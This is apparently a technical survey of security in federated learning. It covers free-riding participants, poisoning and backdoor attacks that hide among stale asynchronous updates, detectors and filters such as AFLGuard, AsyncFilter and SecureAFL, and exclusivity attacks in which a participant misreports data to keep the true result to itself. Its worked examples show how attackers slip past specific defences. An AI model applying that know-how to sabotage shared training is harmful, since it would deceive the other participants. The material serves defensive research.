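Each round, the joint model's distance from the target shrinks to two thirds of its previous value. It would shrink to half if C trained honestly or stayed away. The model still reaches the target, but it needs 12 rounds instead of 7 to bring the distance below 1% of its original value.

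If free-riders make up a share $q$ of the average and honest training leaves a share $\eta$ of the distance, the joint model leaves a share $q+(1-q)\eta$. Plain copies have the same effect as a smaller step size at the server, so the server could cancel the delay by taking larger steps if $q$ were known.

Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, proved a more general result for FedAvg. If $\tilde\theta^t$ is the global model with free-riders and $\theta^t$ is the one that the honest participants would produce alone, then

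$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde\theta^t-\theta^t\big] \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The proof covers plain and disguised copies, and assumes that

- honest training converges on average without the free-riders;
- each honest participant's loss is shaped like a simple bowl (a quadratic) around its minimum;
- the randomness in local training is Gaussian, with a constant size;
- every participant takes part in every synchronous round.

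The theorem concerns the average over many runs, so a single run can still end some distance away. This variation grows with the amount of data that the free-riders *declare*, which sets their weight in FedAvg. Noise added as a disguise increases the variation further. In the example with three participants, noise with variance $\varphi^2$ in every round leaves a lasting variance of $\varphi^2/5$ in the joint model. If the free-rider's noise and the honest participants' randomness both fade to zero, so does the variation.

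Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. Fraboni and colleagues trained five honest participants to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works and added 1, 5 or 45 free-riders. The last column below comes from the formula above with $\eta=\frac{1}{2}$, not from their experiments.

| Free-riders beside five honest participants | Share of the average | Distance kept per round | Rounds to get within 1% |
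|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 7 |
| 1 | 17% | 58% | 9 |
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 17 |
| 45 | 90% | 95% | 90 |

In the experiments, training was slightly slower with five free-riders and extremely slow with 45, where the loss didn't settle within the planned number of rounds. The final accuracy was still similar in every case, and within the range of 30 honest runs from different starting weights. Fraboni and colleagues explain that accuracy on this task levels off long before the loss does. Free-riders would probably reduce final accuracy more on a task where accuracy keeps improving until the end of training.

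The theorem also uses a weak definition of success, which is convergence to the model that A and B could have built without C. If C promised scans of a disease that A and B never see, the joint model will converge and still miss the disease.

Their proof doesn't cover replayed changes, but the same example can be extended to them. Let $x_t$ be the distance to the target after round $t$. If C replays the last change, then

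$$x_{t+1} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{x_t}{2}+\frac{x_t}{2}+2x_t-x_{t-1}\right) = x_t-\frac{x_{t-1}}{3}$$

If C submits a plain copy in the first round and replays after that, the distance goes from 27 to 18, 9, 3, 0 and −1. The model overshoots slightly and then settles. It reaches 0 in four rounds, while three honest participants would only get to 1.7. The replay works like *momentum*, a standard training technique that repeats part of the previous step. Real training is noisier, so the replay may not help there.

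### Returning an out-of-date copy

In synchronous training, a plain copy merely holds the model in place. In FedAsync, C's copy may be several versions old by the time the server merges it. If C returns version $\tau$, the update rule gives

$$w_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,w_{t-1}+\alpha_t\,w_\tau = w_{t-1}-\alpha_t\,(w_{t-1}-w_\tau)$$

C's copy cancels a share $\alpha_t$ of all the progress since version $\tau$.

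The following numbers are calculated rather than measured in an experiment. They use the ten-minute schedule from the first section, in which C downloads version 0 and uploads at minute 10. The distance to the target starts at 100, and A and B each halve it from whichever version they downloaded. One column uses a constant mixing weight of 0.5, and the other multiplies that weight by $1/\sqrt{1+d}$, where $d$ is the staleness.

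| Minute | Sender | Staleness | Distance, constant mixing weight | Distance, weight reduced for staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 62.5 | 66.2 |
| 6 | A | 1 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 40.6 | 47.9 |
| 9 | A | 1 | 32.8 | 40.9 |
| 10 | C (copy of version 0) | 5 | 66.4 | 52.9 |

With the constant weight, C's copy undoes half the progress and leaves the model worse than it was at minute 4. Giving stale copies less weight limits the damage, but the model still falls back to roughly where it was between minutes 6 and 8. *Aggregation Delayed Federated Learning* (2021) also notes that such weights help FedAsync but don't eliminate the effect of staleness.

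Part of this setback comes from C being slow. If C had trained honestly on version 0, it would have sent a model at distance 50, and the global model would have ended at 41.4 or 42.7, both worse than the distance just before C's upload. A sudden drop in quality is therefore weak evidence of free-riding.

In this simplified setting, the model still reaches the target eventually, as long as staleness is capped and the honest participants keep training. C can also avoid the damage by returning its copy immediately. If no other update has arrived, the copy is identical to the current model, so merging it changes nothing. C then gets another download for almost no work, although a reply within seconds may look suspicious.

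Returning an unchanged copy of the model does less harm in FedBuff, where participants send only differences, because the difference is zero however old the copy is. A zero difference makes the server's next step smaller, but it can't move the model back toward an older version.

Experiments on free-riding with asynchronous updates are scarce. *OPTION* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the first work to focus on this problem. Its system charges participants credits for each download and pays them credits for verified contributions. The download fee should be at least as high as the estimated cost of contributing an update, so that free-riding isn't the cheaper way to get the model. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) argues more broadly for such payments, on the grounds that it is unrealistic to expect participants to follow the rules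 regardless of their own interests.

In simulations with 80 participants, OPTION reached an accuracy of 85.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.1% for an earlier payment scheme for asynchronous training. Participants also sent at least 24% more updates than under the rival schemes. Pan and colleagues measured accuracy, spending and how many participants stayed offline, but they didn't measure how often the server detected fake updates or test stale copies. A fee deters C only if the server can recognise a real contribution, since otherwise C could pay for its downloads with credits from fake updates.

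### Telling fakes from real training

The server can catch a plain copy by subtracting the model it sent from the model it got back. Under FedAsync, it must subtract the version that C downloaded, because an old copy differs from the current model and might pass for a real update. The other fake updates are harder to catch, and robust aggregation helps little because a free-rider's update is rarely an outlier.

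Lin and colleagues' detector, STD-DAGMM, was the first designed to detect free-riders. A neural network compresses each update to a few numbers and then reconstructs the update from them. The detector combines the compressed numbers, two measures of the reconstruction error, and the standard deviation of the update's entries. It then estimates how common each combination is and flags the updates with the rarest combinations as suspicious.

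The standard deviation helps detection because a replayed change is an average, and averages tend to vary less than individual updates. In tests with 99 honest participants and one free-rider, the detector without the standard deviation missed replays early in training when the server took small steps, and missed noisy replays altogether. STD-DAGMM gave the free-rider the highest suspicion score in both cases. With 20 free-riders among 100 participants, no threshold separated all the free-riders from the honest participants. All of these tests were synchronous and used a small network on MNIST.

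In one experiment, participants joined only some of the rounds, so a free-rider's two most recent downloads were several rounds apart. The difference between them, which the free-rider submitted as its update, was much larger than an honest update, and the detector caught all 20 free-riders. A slow free-rider in asynchronous training would have the same problem, although it could scale the difference down to a more plausible size.

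Another approach is to demand evidence of training. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) has each participant embed a private trigger and later reveal it. In a test with three honest participants and two free-riders, one free-rider returned old parameters, and its trigger worked almost 0% of the time. The other used Neural Cleanse to search for a working trigger, but the result worked only 18.5% of the time. A working trigger proves that a participant trained something into the model, but the participant could have done that with very little useful data.

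*FRIDA* (2024) instead uses privacy attacks to detect participants who don't contribute. It tries to infer facts about a participant's training data from the update, on the principle that an update made without data contains no such information. Stronger privacy protection would presumably make it harder to confirm that honest participants had trained on data. Secure aggregation is an obstacle for all methods that examine individual updates, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

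### Participants that begin honestly and then stop

Lin and colleagues assumed that a free-rider cheats in every round. A hospital might instead train properly for a few rounds and stop when its budget runs out. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that a free-rider can evade an earlier detector, WEF-defense, by training honestly for just two rounds.

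In WEF-defense, each participant counts how often each weight in the network's second-to-last layer changes by more than the average amount during local training. It sends these counts, called the weight evolving frequency (WEF), to the server along with its model. The defense adds up each participant's counts over all rounds and looks for unusual totals, so a few honest rounds can hide later cheating.

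Nakamura's S2-WEF judges each round separately. The server knows the past global models, so it can calculate the table $F_g$ that a replay would produce and compare it with each participant's table $F_i$:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\cos(F_i, F_g)}{\lVert F_i-F_g\rVert_2+\varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A high $\gamma_i$ means the participant's table looks like a replay. A separate score catches random noise by measuring how much each table differs from the other participants' tables. S2-WEF groups the participants by both scores. If one group stands out clearly and at least half its members exceed the threshold for either score, the server treats the whole group as free-riders.

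In the main experiments, one of ten participants stopped training after the second round. The table shows F1 scores for replayed changes. F1 combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of free-riding that the server catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. WEF-defense ran without adding up the rounds, to make the comparison fairer to it.

| Dataset | Participants' data | STD-DAGMM | WEF-defense | S2-WEF |
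|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Similar | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Adult (census records) | Similar | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Different | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Different | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Across four datasets and five kinds of fake update, S2-WEF averaged at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. STD-DAGMM did much worse than in its original tests. Nakamura suggests this may be partly because STD-DAGMM has to learn from honest updates first, and the participants' data changed between training and testing.

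S2-WEF's error rates look worse when there are no free-riders. Its false-positive rate was then 8.8% on Adult and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, or about one false accusation per round in a federation of ten. The design may contribute to this because it always sets the threshold for unusual tables just below the highest score, so at least one participant exceeds it in every round. The grouping step is then the main safeguard against false accusations.

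Unusual data causes mistakes too. S2-WEF's lowest average, 0.861, was on the Adult dataset when the participants' data differed. Nakamura traced this to one of the five runs, in which an honest participant's table happened to look like a replay.

A false accusation does limited harm here. The server leaves the accused participant's update out of that round's average, and the accuracy of the global model changed by at most 1.1 percentage points in the tests. But the server still sends the same global model to everyone, including the participants it has just caught, so a free-rider loses nothing unless the operator adds a penalty.

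S2-WEF should only partly work in asynchronous training. The server could log which versions C downloaded and calculate the replays that C could make from them. But it could not compare C's update with a batch of others from the same starting model, so it would be less able to recognise random noise. A slow but honest participant might also look unusual because its update is stale.

### Scoring contributions without test data

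To reward participants, a server must measure how much each one contributed, not just detect who cheated. It can do this by testing every update on its own data, if it has any. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for servers without data, which calculates a score from the update alone.

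They take the change $M$ in the network's last layer, which has one row per class, and calculate the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$. These show how the change is distributed over different directions. After scaling them to add up to 1, the score is their entropy:

$$S = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The score is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for an update spread evenly over ten directions and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for one spread evenly over two. Participants with more classes in their data tend to score higher. The full method, SpectralFuse, combines this score with a measure of how closely each update agrees with the global one, and gives more weight to whichever measure ranks the participants more consistently over time.

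Ukaye and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy each participant could reach by training alone. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation was between 0.74 and 0.97, depending on how they divided the data. On a medical dataset of skin images with six participants, it was 0.86. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with 100 participants, it was 0.40, which is too weak to base payments on.

In one free-rider test, one of five participants duplicated a handful of examples until its dataset looked as large as the others'. An outlier test on the participants' scores usually identified it from the middle of training onwards, but earlier in training the test missed it more often and sometimes flagged an honest participant. A small clinic with only a handful of scans could send nearly the same update. The score can therefore show that a contribution is small, but the participant is cheating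 only if it also misreports the size of its dataset.

Participants with specialised data may fare even worse. A hospital that treats a single rare disease would score low on both entropy and stand-alone accuracy, even though no other participant can supply its data. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) includes such participants, called "Mavericks", in its free-rider tests and reports that its own scores still separate useful participants from free-riders.

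The fakes described above, which Ukaye and colleagues didn't test, may also get high entropy scores. Random noise spreads almost evenly over all directions, so the formula should give it nearly the maximum entropy. SpectralFuse's agreement measure would penalize noise, but probably not a replayed change, because that covers everyone's classes and points in roughly the same direction as the global update. C could then be paid for work that A and B did in the previous round.

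Pejo and Biczok (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, found that contribution scores are easy to distort. Participants can manipulate their updates to raise their own scores or lower other people's. The scores also shift substantially when the server switches to a different aggregation rule, even if nobody cheats. In asynchronous training, *Enhancing Convergence in Federated Learning* (2024) measures contribution partly by how fresh an update is, so participants can lose credit because their computer is slow.

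## Are malicious updates harder to catch when they arrive at different times?

Asynchronous training usually makes malicious updates harder to catch. In synchronous training, participants all start from the same model, so honest updates tend to resemble each other, and rules like Krum and the median rely on that resemblance. In asynchronous training, participants start from different versions of the model, so a slow but honest participant can send an update that looks more unusual than an attacker's. The server can tolerate such updates and risk accepting malicious ones, or reject them and exclude slow participants.

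This section covers *poisoning* attacks, in which dishonest participants send harmful updates to lower the model's accuracy or plant a backdoor.

### An honest update that looks worse than a malicious one

Suppose one weight of the model should be 10, and honest training always covers half the remaining distance. C, an honest participant, downloads version 0, where the weight is 0, and calculates a change of +5. By the time C reports, the other participants have moved the weight to 9. B, who is also honest, starts from 9 and sends +0.5, while the attacker, A, starts from 9 and sends −2.

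| Sender | Starting weight | Update | Distance from B's update | Result of adding it to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (honest, fresh) | 9 | +0.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| C (honest, stale) | 0 | +5 | 4.5 | 14 |
| A (malicious) | 9 | −2 | 2.5 | 7 |

If the server accepts every update as close to B's as C's is, it also accepts A's, and would accept even −4 from A. If the server sets a limit of 2, it rejects both A's and C's updates. C's honest update would do more harm than A's, since it leaves the weight 4 away from its target and A's leaves it 3 away. In a synchronous round, B and C would both have started from 9 and sent +0.5, and A's −2 would have stood out.

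### An attack that hides among stale updates

*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much damage this ambiguity allows in *semi-asynchronous* training, where the server combines a batch of updates that started from different model versions, much as FedBuff does. The attacker trains harmful models but keeps them about as unusual as the stalest honest model the server would normally accept.

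The attacker controls 20% of the 60 participants, including at least one of the fastest. It knows the highest staleness in the system, but not the honest participants' data, their models or the server's defence. It also has enough computing power for all its participants to reply as quickly as the fastest honest ones.

This last assumption greatly increases the attackers' influence. Honest participants need between one and six time units to train, and the server combines whatever has arrived after each unit. The 48 honest participants therefore send about 20 updates per batch, while the 12 malicious ones send 12, or 38% of the total. If the server also weights updates by the inverse of their staleness, the attackers get about half the total weight.

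Pang and colleagues tested eight defences of three kinds. Similarity-based defences reject or limit outliers, performance-based ones check each model on trusted data, and entropy-based ones reject models whose predictions are too uncertain. The table shows the accuracy lost under one or two defences of each kind, in percentage points:

| Dataset and participants' data | Median (similarity) | AFLGuard (similarity, with trusted data) | LFR (performance) | Efilter (entropy) |
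|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, similar | 58.8 | 17.6 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, different | 65.8 | 20.2 | 51.2 | 77.9 |
| GTSRB, different | 17.4 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 56.7 | 14.1 | 30.1 | 35.6 |

Across all tests, the loss ranged from 8 to 78 points. If the attacker knew the defence, it could drop the precautions it didn't need, and the Fashion-MNIST model could then lose between 38 and 80 points. The damage also grew when the system allowed higher staleness.

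Six older attacks mostly did much less damage than PoiSAFL. For example, on Fashion-MNIST with median aggregation and similar data across participants, none lowered accuracy by more than about 7 points. But the participants in those attacks trained at ordinary speeds and missed many batches, so some of PoiSAFL's advantage comes from sending more updates rather than from hiding better. Under one defence, FLARE, several older attacks did more damage than PoiSAFL.

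Pang and colleagues suggest two countermeasures, and both could hurt honest participants. The server could compare selected parts of the models, but stale honest models may also differ in those parts. Or it could accept only a random selection of updates from each staleness level, which would discard useful updates when there is no attack.

### Checking updates against trusted data

A server with some data of its own can calculate what a reasonable update looks like. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, have the server train on a small, clean dataset and compare each arriving update $g_i$ with its own update $g_s$. It accepts $g_i$ only if

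$$\lVert g_i-g_s\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert g_s\rVert$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much deviation the server tolerates. If the server rejects an update, the global model doesn't change, but the participant still gets the current version. In the example, the server's own update from 9 would be +0.5. With $\lambda=1.5$, it would accept anything from −0.25 to +1.25, so it would reject A's −2 but also C's +5. An attacker can still push the weight slightly backwards, but only half as far as an honest update moves it forwards.

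The server in the experiments had 100 trusted examples and recalculated its own update every ten steps. With 20% of participants malicious, the error rate on MNIST was 7% under every attack, compared with 6% without an attack. On CIFAR-10, it was between 29% and 36%, compared with 26%. The MNIST error rate stayed low with as many as 45% of participants malicious. Training on the 100 examples alone gave an error rate of 21% on MNIST, so the participants' updates were still needed.

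The trusted examples didn't have to be representative. Even when they all showed the same digit, the error rate was only 11% to 12%. But to choose $\lambda$, Fang and colleagues used 200 further examples drawn from the same distribution as the participants' combined data. A consortium of hospitals may find it hard to give the server even that much data.

They also prove a bound on the final error for any number of attackers, assuming a simple loss function and similar data among participants. The bound doesn't help at the experiments' $\lambda$ values of 1.5 and 1.8. When $\lambda$ is at least 1, an update of zero passes the test, and if every participant sent zeros, the model would never improve. When they set $\lambda$ to 0.5 on MNIST, the server rejected many honest updates and the error rate was high.

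*Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents Belisa, a method that uses publicly available data instead. The server trains a reference model on this data and measures how its *features*, the internal signals a network produces when it processes an input, differ from those of each participant's model. It then groups the participants by these differences and filters out the models it identifies as malicious. This avoids directly comparing weights, which may differ a lot between honest models that started from different versions.

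Across six datasets and five attacks, Belisa's average error rate was 0.42 times that of the rival methods. It also combined updates 12.3 times faster on average. Belisa presumably works best when the public data resembles the task, which is more likely for photographs of animals than for scans of a rare disease.

### Comparing updates that started from the same place

A server without data can still make fairer comparisons by grouping updates by staleness. Kang and Li (2024), in *AsyncFilter*, plotted the updates from a training run and found that those with the same staleness cluster around a common centre, with differences in the participants' data spreading them around it. Their server therefore keeps a running average for each staleness level and measures how far each update is from its level's average. C's +5 would look normal next to other updates that started from version 0.

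The server scales the distances to scores between 0 and 1 and sorts them into three clusters. It rejects the cluster with the highest scores, accepts the one with the lowest, and lets the middle one contribute later. With only two clusters, it rejected too many honest participants with unusual data, and accuracy was lower under all four attacks.

The experiments had 100 participants, and the server combined updates whenever 40 had arrived. The table shows the accuracy on CINIC-10, an extended version of CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%:

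| Attack | 20 attackers, FedBuff alone | 20 attackers, with AsyncFilter | 40 attackers, FedBuff alone | 40 attackers, with AsyncFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed updates | 10.0% | 49.2% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Small added noise | 26.3% | 53.2% | 10.0% | 34.5% |
| Min-Max | 17.3% | 56.8% | 10.0% | 46.9% |
| Min-Sum | 51.3% | 52.3% | 51.7% | 46.9% |

(Min-Max and Min-Sum keep malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as these are to each other.)

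Without attackers, AsyncFilter reached 53.4% and FedBuff alone reached 56.0%. AsyncFilter did better under the Min-Max attack than with no attack, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. Kang and Li don't report how often the filter rejected honest participants. It must sometimes reject them, because one of the three clusters always has the highest scores, even if everyone is honest.

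AsyncFilter seems well suited to stopping PoiSAFL, whose attackers reply quickly but send models as unusual as very stale ones. In PoiSAFL's experiments, though, the 12 attackers would share the lowest staleness level with only about eight honest participants. The attackers would therefore dominate the average for that level, and the honest participants might look like the outliers. Neither paper tests AsyncFilter against PoiSAFL.

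FedHAN, which Wang, Ye and colleagues, in *FedHAN*, designed for semi-asynchronous training, compares each participant with the server's own history. The server stores the latest update from every participant. It measures the distance between that update and the *global* update that the server made from the same version:

$$s_{j,i} = \lVert \check g(w_{j,i}) - \bar g(w_{j,i})\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar g$ is participant $i$'s latest update in round $j$, and $\check g$ is the matching global update. Weak devices may train only part of the model, and the server then fills the gaps from earlier updates. If the scores form more than one group or include outliers, the server splits them into two clusters and removes the participants in the higher-scoring cluster.

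In the detection tests, 10 of 50 participants were malicious. FedHAN made no mistakes against the trim attack, a standard way of distorting updates. For backdoors and flipped labels, its overall accuracy was between 82% and 91%. According to the paper's table, FedHAN wrongly flagged 12% to 31% of honest participants and missed 5% to 14% of attackers in these tests, but the paper's text gives the two ranges the other way round.

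The text is probably right. In one CIFAR-10 test, a rival detector had error rates of 78% and 17% and an accuracy of 75%. That accuracy is closer to the roughly 71% expected if the detector missed 78% of attackers than to the 34% expected if it wrongly accused 78% of honest participants. FedHAN therefore probably flags between 5% and 14% of honest participants under these two attacks.

The model may already be damaged by the time the server identifies an attacker, so FedHAN returns to an earlier version and repeats the training without the attackers. It estimates most of the honest updates from stored records and collects exact ones from participants early on and at regular intervals. In recovery tests with up to 40% of participants malicious, the backdoor success rate fell to about 12.7%. The server must store four model-sized records per participant, plus every update from the rounds it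 may have to repeat.

### Comparing participants with their own past

SecureAFL, by Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, works with one update at a time and needs no trusted data. The server compares a participant's new update $g_i$ with its previous one $g_i'$, and divides the difference by how far the global model moved between the versions they started from, $w'$ and $w$:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert g_i-g_i'\rVert}{\lVert w-w'\rVert}$$

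In the example, an honest participant sends +5 from a weight of 0 and +0.5 from a weight of 9. Its update changes by 4.5 while the weight changes by 9, so its ratio is $4.5/9=0.5$ however long it takes. If A sends an honest +5 and then −2, its ratio is $7/9\approx0.78$. The server accepts an update if its ratio is within the lowest 80% of all ratios so far. But an attacker who lies consistently, by sending −5 and then −0.5, also has a ratio of 0.5.

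As a second safeguard, the server therefore uses the other participants' past updates to estimate what each would send if it started from the current model. It then takes the coordinate-wise median of these estimates and the new update, or of the estimates alone if the new update failed the first test. The estimates give the server a full set of updates to compare even though only one has arrived.

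The convergence proof requires fewer than $(n-1)/2$ attackers among $n$ participants, or at most 24 out of 50, and the experiments went up to 40%. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious participants, with backdoor success rates in brackets:

| Attack | No defence | AFLGuard | SecureAFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 25% | 23% |
| Random noise | 80% | 37% | 30% |
| Min-Max | 84% | 39% | 32% |
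| Adapted to the defence | 86% | 37% | 35% |
| Distributed backdoor | 86% (100%) | 42% (30%) | 26% (5%) |

Both safeguards matter. Under one backdoor attack on Fashion-MNIST, the full system had an error rate of 18% and a backdoor success rate of 7%. These rates were 72% and 90% with only the first test, and 34% and 41% with only the estimates and the median. The estimates are rough, and late in training their typical error was still 59% of the length of the true update.

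Gao and colleagues don't test SecureAFL against the PoiSAFL attack, which they mistakenly list as a defence. Storage could also become a problem with larger models, because the server must store a few model-sized records for each participant. These records took less than half a gigabyte for the paper's small network, but a model with a billion weights would need about 600 gigabytes for 50 participants with three records each.

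Secure aggregation rules out all five defences, as well as Krum. Gao and colleagues suggest it as an optional addition, but it's hard to see how the server could then calculate each participant's ratio.

### The cost to slow but honest participants

Slow participants already have less influence because they send fewer updates. Ma, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *FedStaleWeight*, calculate a participant's expected staleness from how often everyone reports. If participant $i$ sends $r_i$ updates per hour and the buffer holds $b$ updates, then

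$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_i] = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_j \frac{r_j}{r_i}-1\right)$$

A, B and C from the earlier schedule send 20, 15 and 6 updates per hour. If the server merges each one immediately ($b=1$), A's expected staleness is about 1 and C's is about 5.8. C already has less influence because it reports rarely, and reducing the weight of stale updates lowers its influence further.

FedStaleWeight does the opposite, weighting each update in proportion to $b\,\mathbb{E}[\tau_i]+1$, using a running average of the participant's staleness. One update from C then counts as much as 3.3 updates from A, and all three participants have equal influence.

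To see what this means for C, suppose A's and B's data favour a value of 0 for some weight and C's data favours 12. Training then settles near the average of these values, weighted by influence:

| Treatment of C's updates | C's influence | Where the weight settles | Distance from C's ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedStaleWeight | 33% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| No staleness weighting | 15% | 1.8 | 10.2 |
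| Reduced by $1/\sqrt{1+d}$, as in FedBuff | 9% | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| Rejected by a filter | 0% | 0 | 12.0 |

The difference matters most when slow participants have unusual data, for example if old phones are common in a region with its own dialect. Chang and colleagues described this pull towards fast participants in their 2025 work on participation imbalance. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, where participants had different data, FedStaleWeight reached a higher accuracy than FedBuff and did so sooner.

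Giving slow participants more weight could tempt fast ones to pretend to be slow. Ma and colleagues show that with enough participants this doesn't benefit them, because whoever slows down also reports less often. But they assume that participants want to maximize their influence over the whole of training. An attacker that needs only one harmful update to get through could still gain by waiting. Equal influence would, however, help against fast attackers like PoiSAFL's, whose share of the total weight would fall from 38–50% to 20%.

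The filters can also exclude honest participants. SecureAFL's first test always cuts off the top 20% of ratios, so it rejects roughly one update in five even when everyone is honest and behaves consistently. SecureAFL also uses estimates to include a slow participant between reports, but taking the median can still leave a minority with no influence. With ideal values of 0, 0 and 12, the median is 0, the same as if the server had rejected C.

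The experiments provide little evidence of how often slow participants suffer this way. For AFLGuard and SecureAFL, the researchers gave each update a random delay, by default between 0 and 10 global updates, regardless of who sent it, so no participant was consistently slow. The delays were also short. By Ma and colleagues' formula, 50 equally fast participants would have an average staleness of 49 if the server merged every update immediately. Kang and Li simulated lasting differences in speed, but they report the accuracy of the global model as a whole, which can be high even when the model fits the slow participants' data poorly.

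### Watermarks and theft

All of these experiments measure damage to the shared model by its accuracy, its error rate or the success of a backdoor. They don't test whether a participant can remove someone else's watermark or steal the model.

A participant can leak the model, or strip the watermarks from its own copy as in MODA, without sending a suspicious update. A free-rider could also get past some of the filters. An update of zero passes AFLGuard's test whenever $\lambda$ is at least 1, and a participant that always sends zeros has a ratio of 0 in SecureAFL, the smoothest possible value. The filters are more relevant to attacks that depend on distorted updates, such as FedThief, in which the attacker keeps a good model for itself.

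Filtering may weaken honest participants' evidence of ownership. SecureAFL kept backdoor success rates at or below 10% even when a fifth of the participants were planting the backdoor, and it might suppress a trigger-set watermark in the same way. A single participant's watermark would have even less support than that backdoor had. If the server keeps rejecting a slow participant's updates, that participant's watermark may never get into the global model.

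## How can a participant keep a good model and deny it to the others?

A participant can send distorted updates and correct for the distortion in its own copy, so it has a better model than the participants who trusted the shared one. It can also cooperate until it has a good model, then stop before the others have one.

In an *exclusivity attack*, the attacker wants a good model for itself and a worse one for the others. Competitors have a reason to do this. Two banks that train a fraud detector together both want an accurate detector, but each may also benefit if the other's is worse. By contrast, a free-rider only wants the model, and an ordinary poisoning attacker spoils its own copy along with everyone else's.

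In the simplest case, A and B each estimate some quantity and a server publishes the average. A's estimate is 10 and B's is 14, so the honest average is 12. A adds 6 to its estimate and reports 16. The server publishes 15, which is 3 too high. A knows that averaging halved the 6 it added, so it subtracts 3 and gets 12. B can't do the same because it doesn't know that A inflated its estimate.

### When a liar can still work out the truth

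*Non-cooperative computation* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2005) provides the theory behind these attacks. In its model, each participant holds one input, a trusted centre calculates a function of all the inputs, and everyone hears the result. Participants want the correct result above all, and also prefer that the others don't get it. A participant will therefore lie about its input only if it can still work out the correct result afterwards.

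Suppose A, B and C each hold a 0 or a 1, and want to know whether the number of 1s is even. If A lies, the answer is always wrong, so A can reverse it to get the right one. But if they want to know the majority value, lying is risky. Suppose A has a 1, reports a 0, and hears that the majority is 0. If B and C both have 0s, that's correct. If only one of them does, the true majority is 1, and A can't tell which case it is in.

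For functions with a yes-or-no result, Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that being honest is a participant's best response to the others' honesty exactly when the function is neither *reversible* nor *dominated*. A function is reversible if some participant's lie always flips the result. It is dominated if one value of some participant's input settles the result, while the other value leaves it open. For example, suppose the function computes whether participants A, B and C all have a 1. If A has a 0, it knows that the answer is no, but it can report a 1, which gives B and C a false yes if they both have a 1.

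A can easily undo the effect of its own false report on an average if it knows how many numbers were averaged. If it doesn't, a single false report may leave A as unable to recover the true average as everyone else. *Long-term Data Sharing under Exclusivity Attacks* (Gafni and Tennenholtz, 2022) shows that A can get around this by reporting twice.

Suppose A has two data points, 16 and 20, and the others have four points that add up to 60. The true average is $96/6=16$. A reports a 0 instead of its first point and sees an average of 12. The others could have four points adding up to 60, or nine adding up to 120. A then reports another 0, and the average falls to 10. With $a_1=12$ and $a_2=10$, A can calculate the number of other points $N_O$ and their sum $S_O$:

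$$N_O = \frac{a_1-2a_2}{a_2-a_1} = 4, \qquad S_O = a_1(N_O+1) = 60$$

A now knows the true average is 16, while everyone else believes it is 10. Limiting each participant to one report wouldn't reliably prevent this, because A could register under two names.

### Why timing matters

Gafni and Tennenholtz compare two ways of sharing data. In the *continuous* protocol, participants send data whenever they like, and everyone gets a new result after each update. One participant can send up to $\ell$ updates in a row. In the *periodic* protocol, the server collects data in rounds and publishes one result per round. The continuous protocol resembles FedAsync and the periodic one resembles training in rounds, except that participants send data points rather than model updates.

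They call a task *vulnerable* if some participant has a strategy that misleads the others in at least one situation and always lets that participant infer the true result. A stronger definition requires the strategy to mislead the others in every situation. They study linear regression and *k-center* clustering, which picks $k$ of the data points as centres so that no point is too far from its nearest centre.

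| Task | Continuous, others misled in at least one situation | Continuous, others misled in every situation | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with $d$ features | Possible with $\ell=1$ | Possible with $\ell\ge d+2$ | Impossible |
| k-center with $k\ge3$ | Possible with $\ell=1$ | Impossible | Impossible |

Gafni and Tennenholtz call the weaker kind of attack a *sneak attack*. A can use it when the current regression line is exactly the line A would get from its own new data. A then knows that reporting the data honestly would leave the line unchanged. Instead, it reports only some of the points, which tilts the line for everyone else, and sends the rest once more data arrives. A never invents a data point, and could blame the missing points on data cleaning.

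A similar attack works on k-center. Suppose $k=3$ and the current centres are −0.001, 0 and 0.001, so all earlier data must be very close to zero. A has the points 1, 2, 10 and 100, and can work out that the correct centres are now 1, 10 and 100. It reports only the point 1, so the others don't learn about the two distant clusters until A chooses to send the rest.

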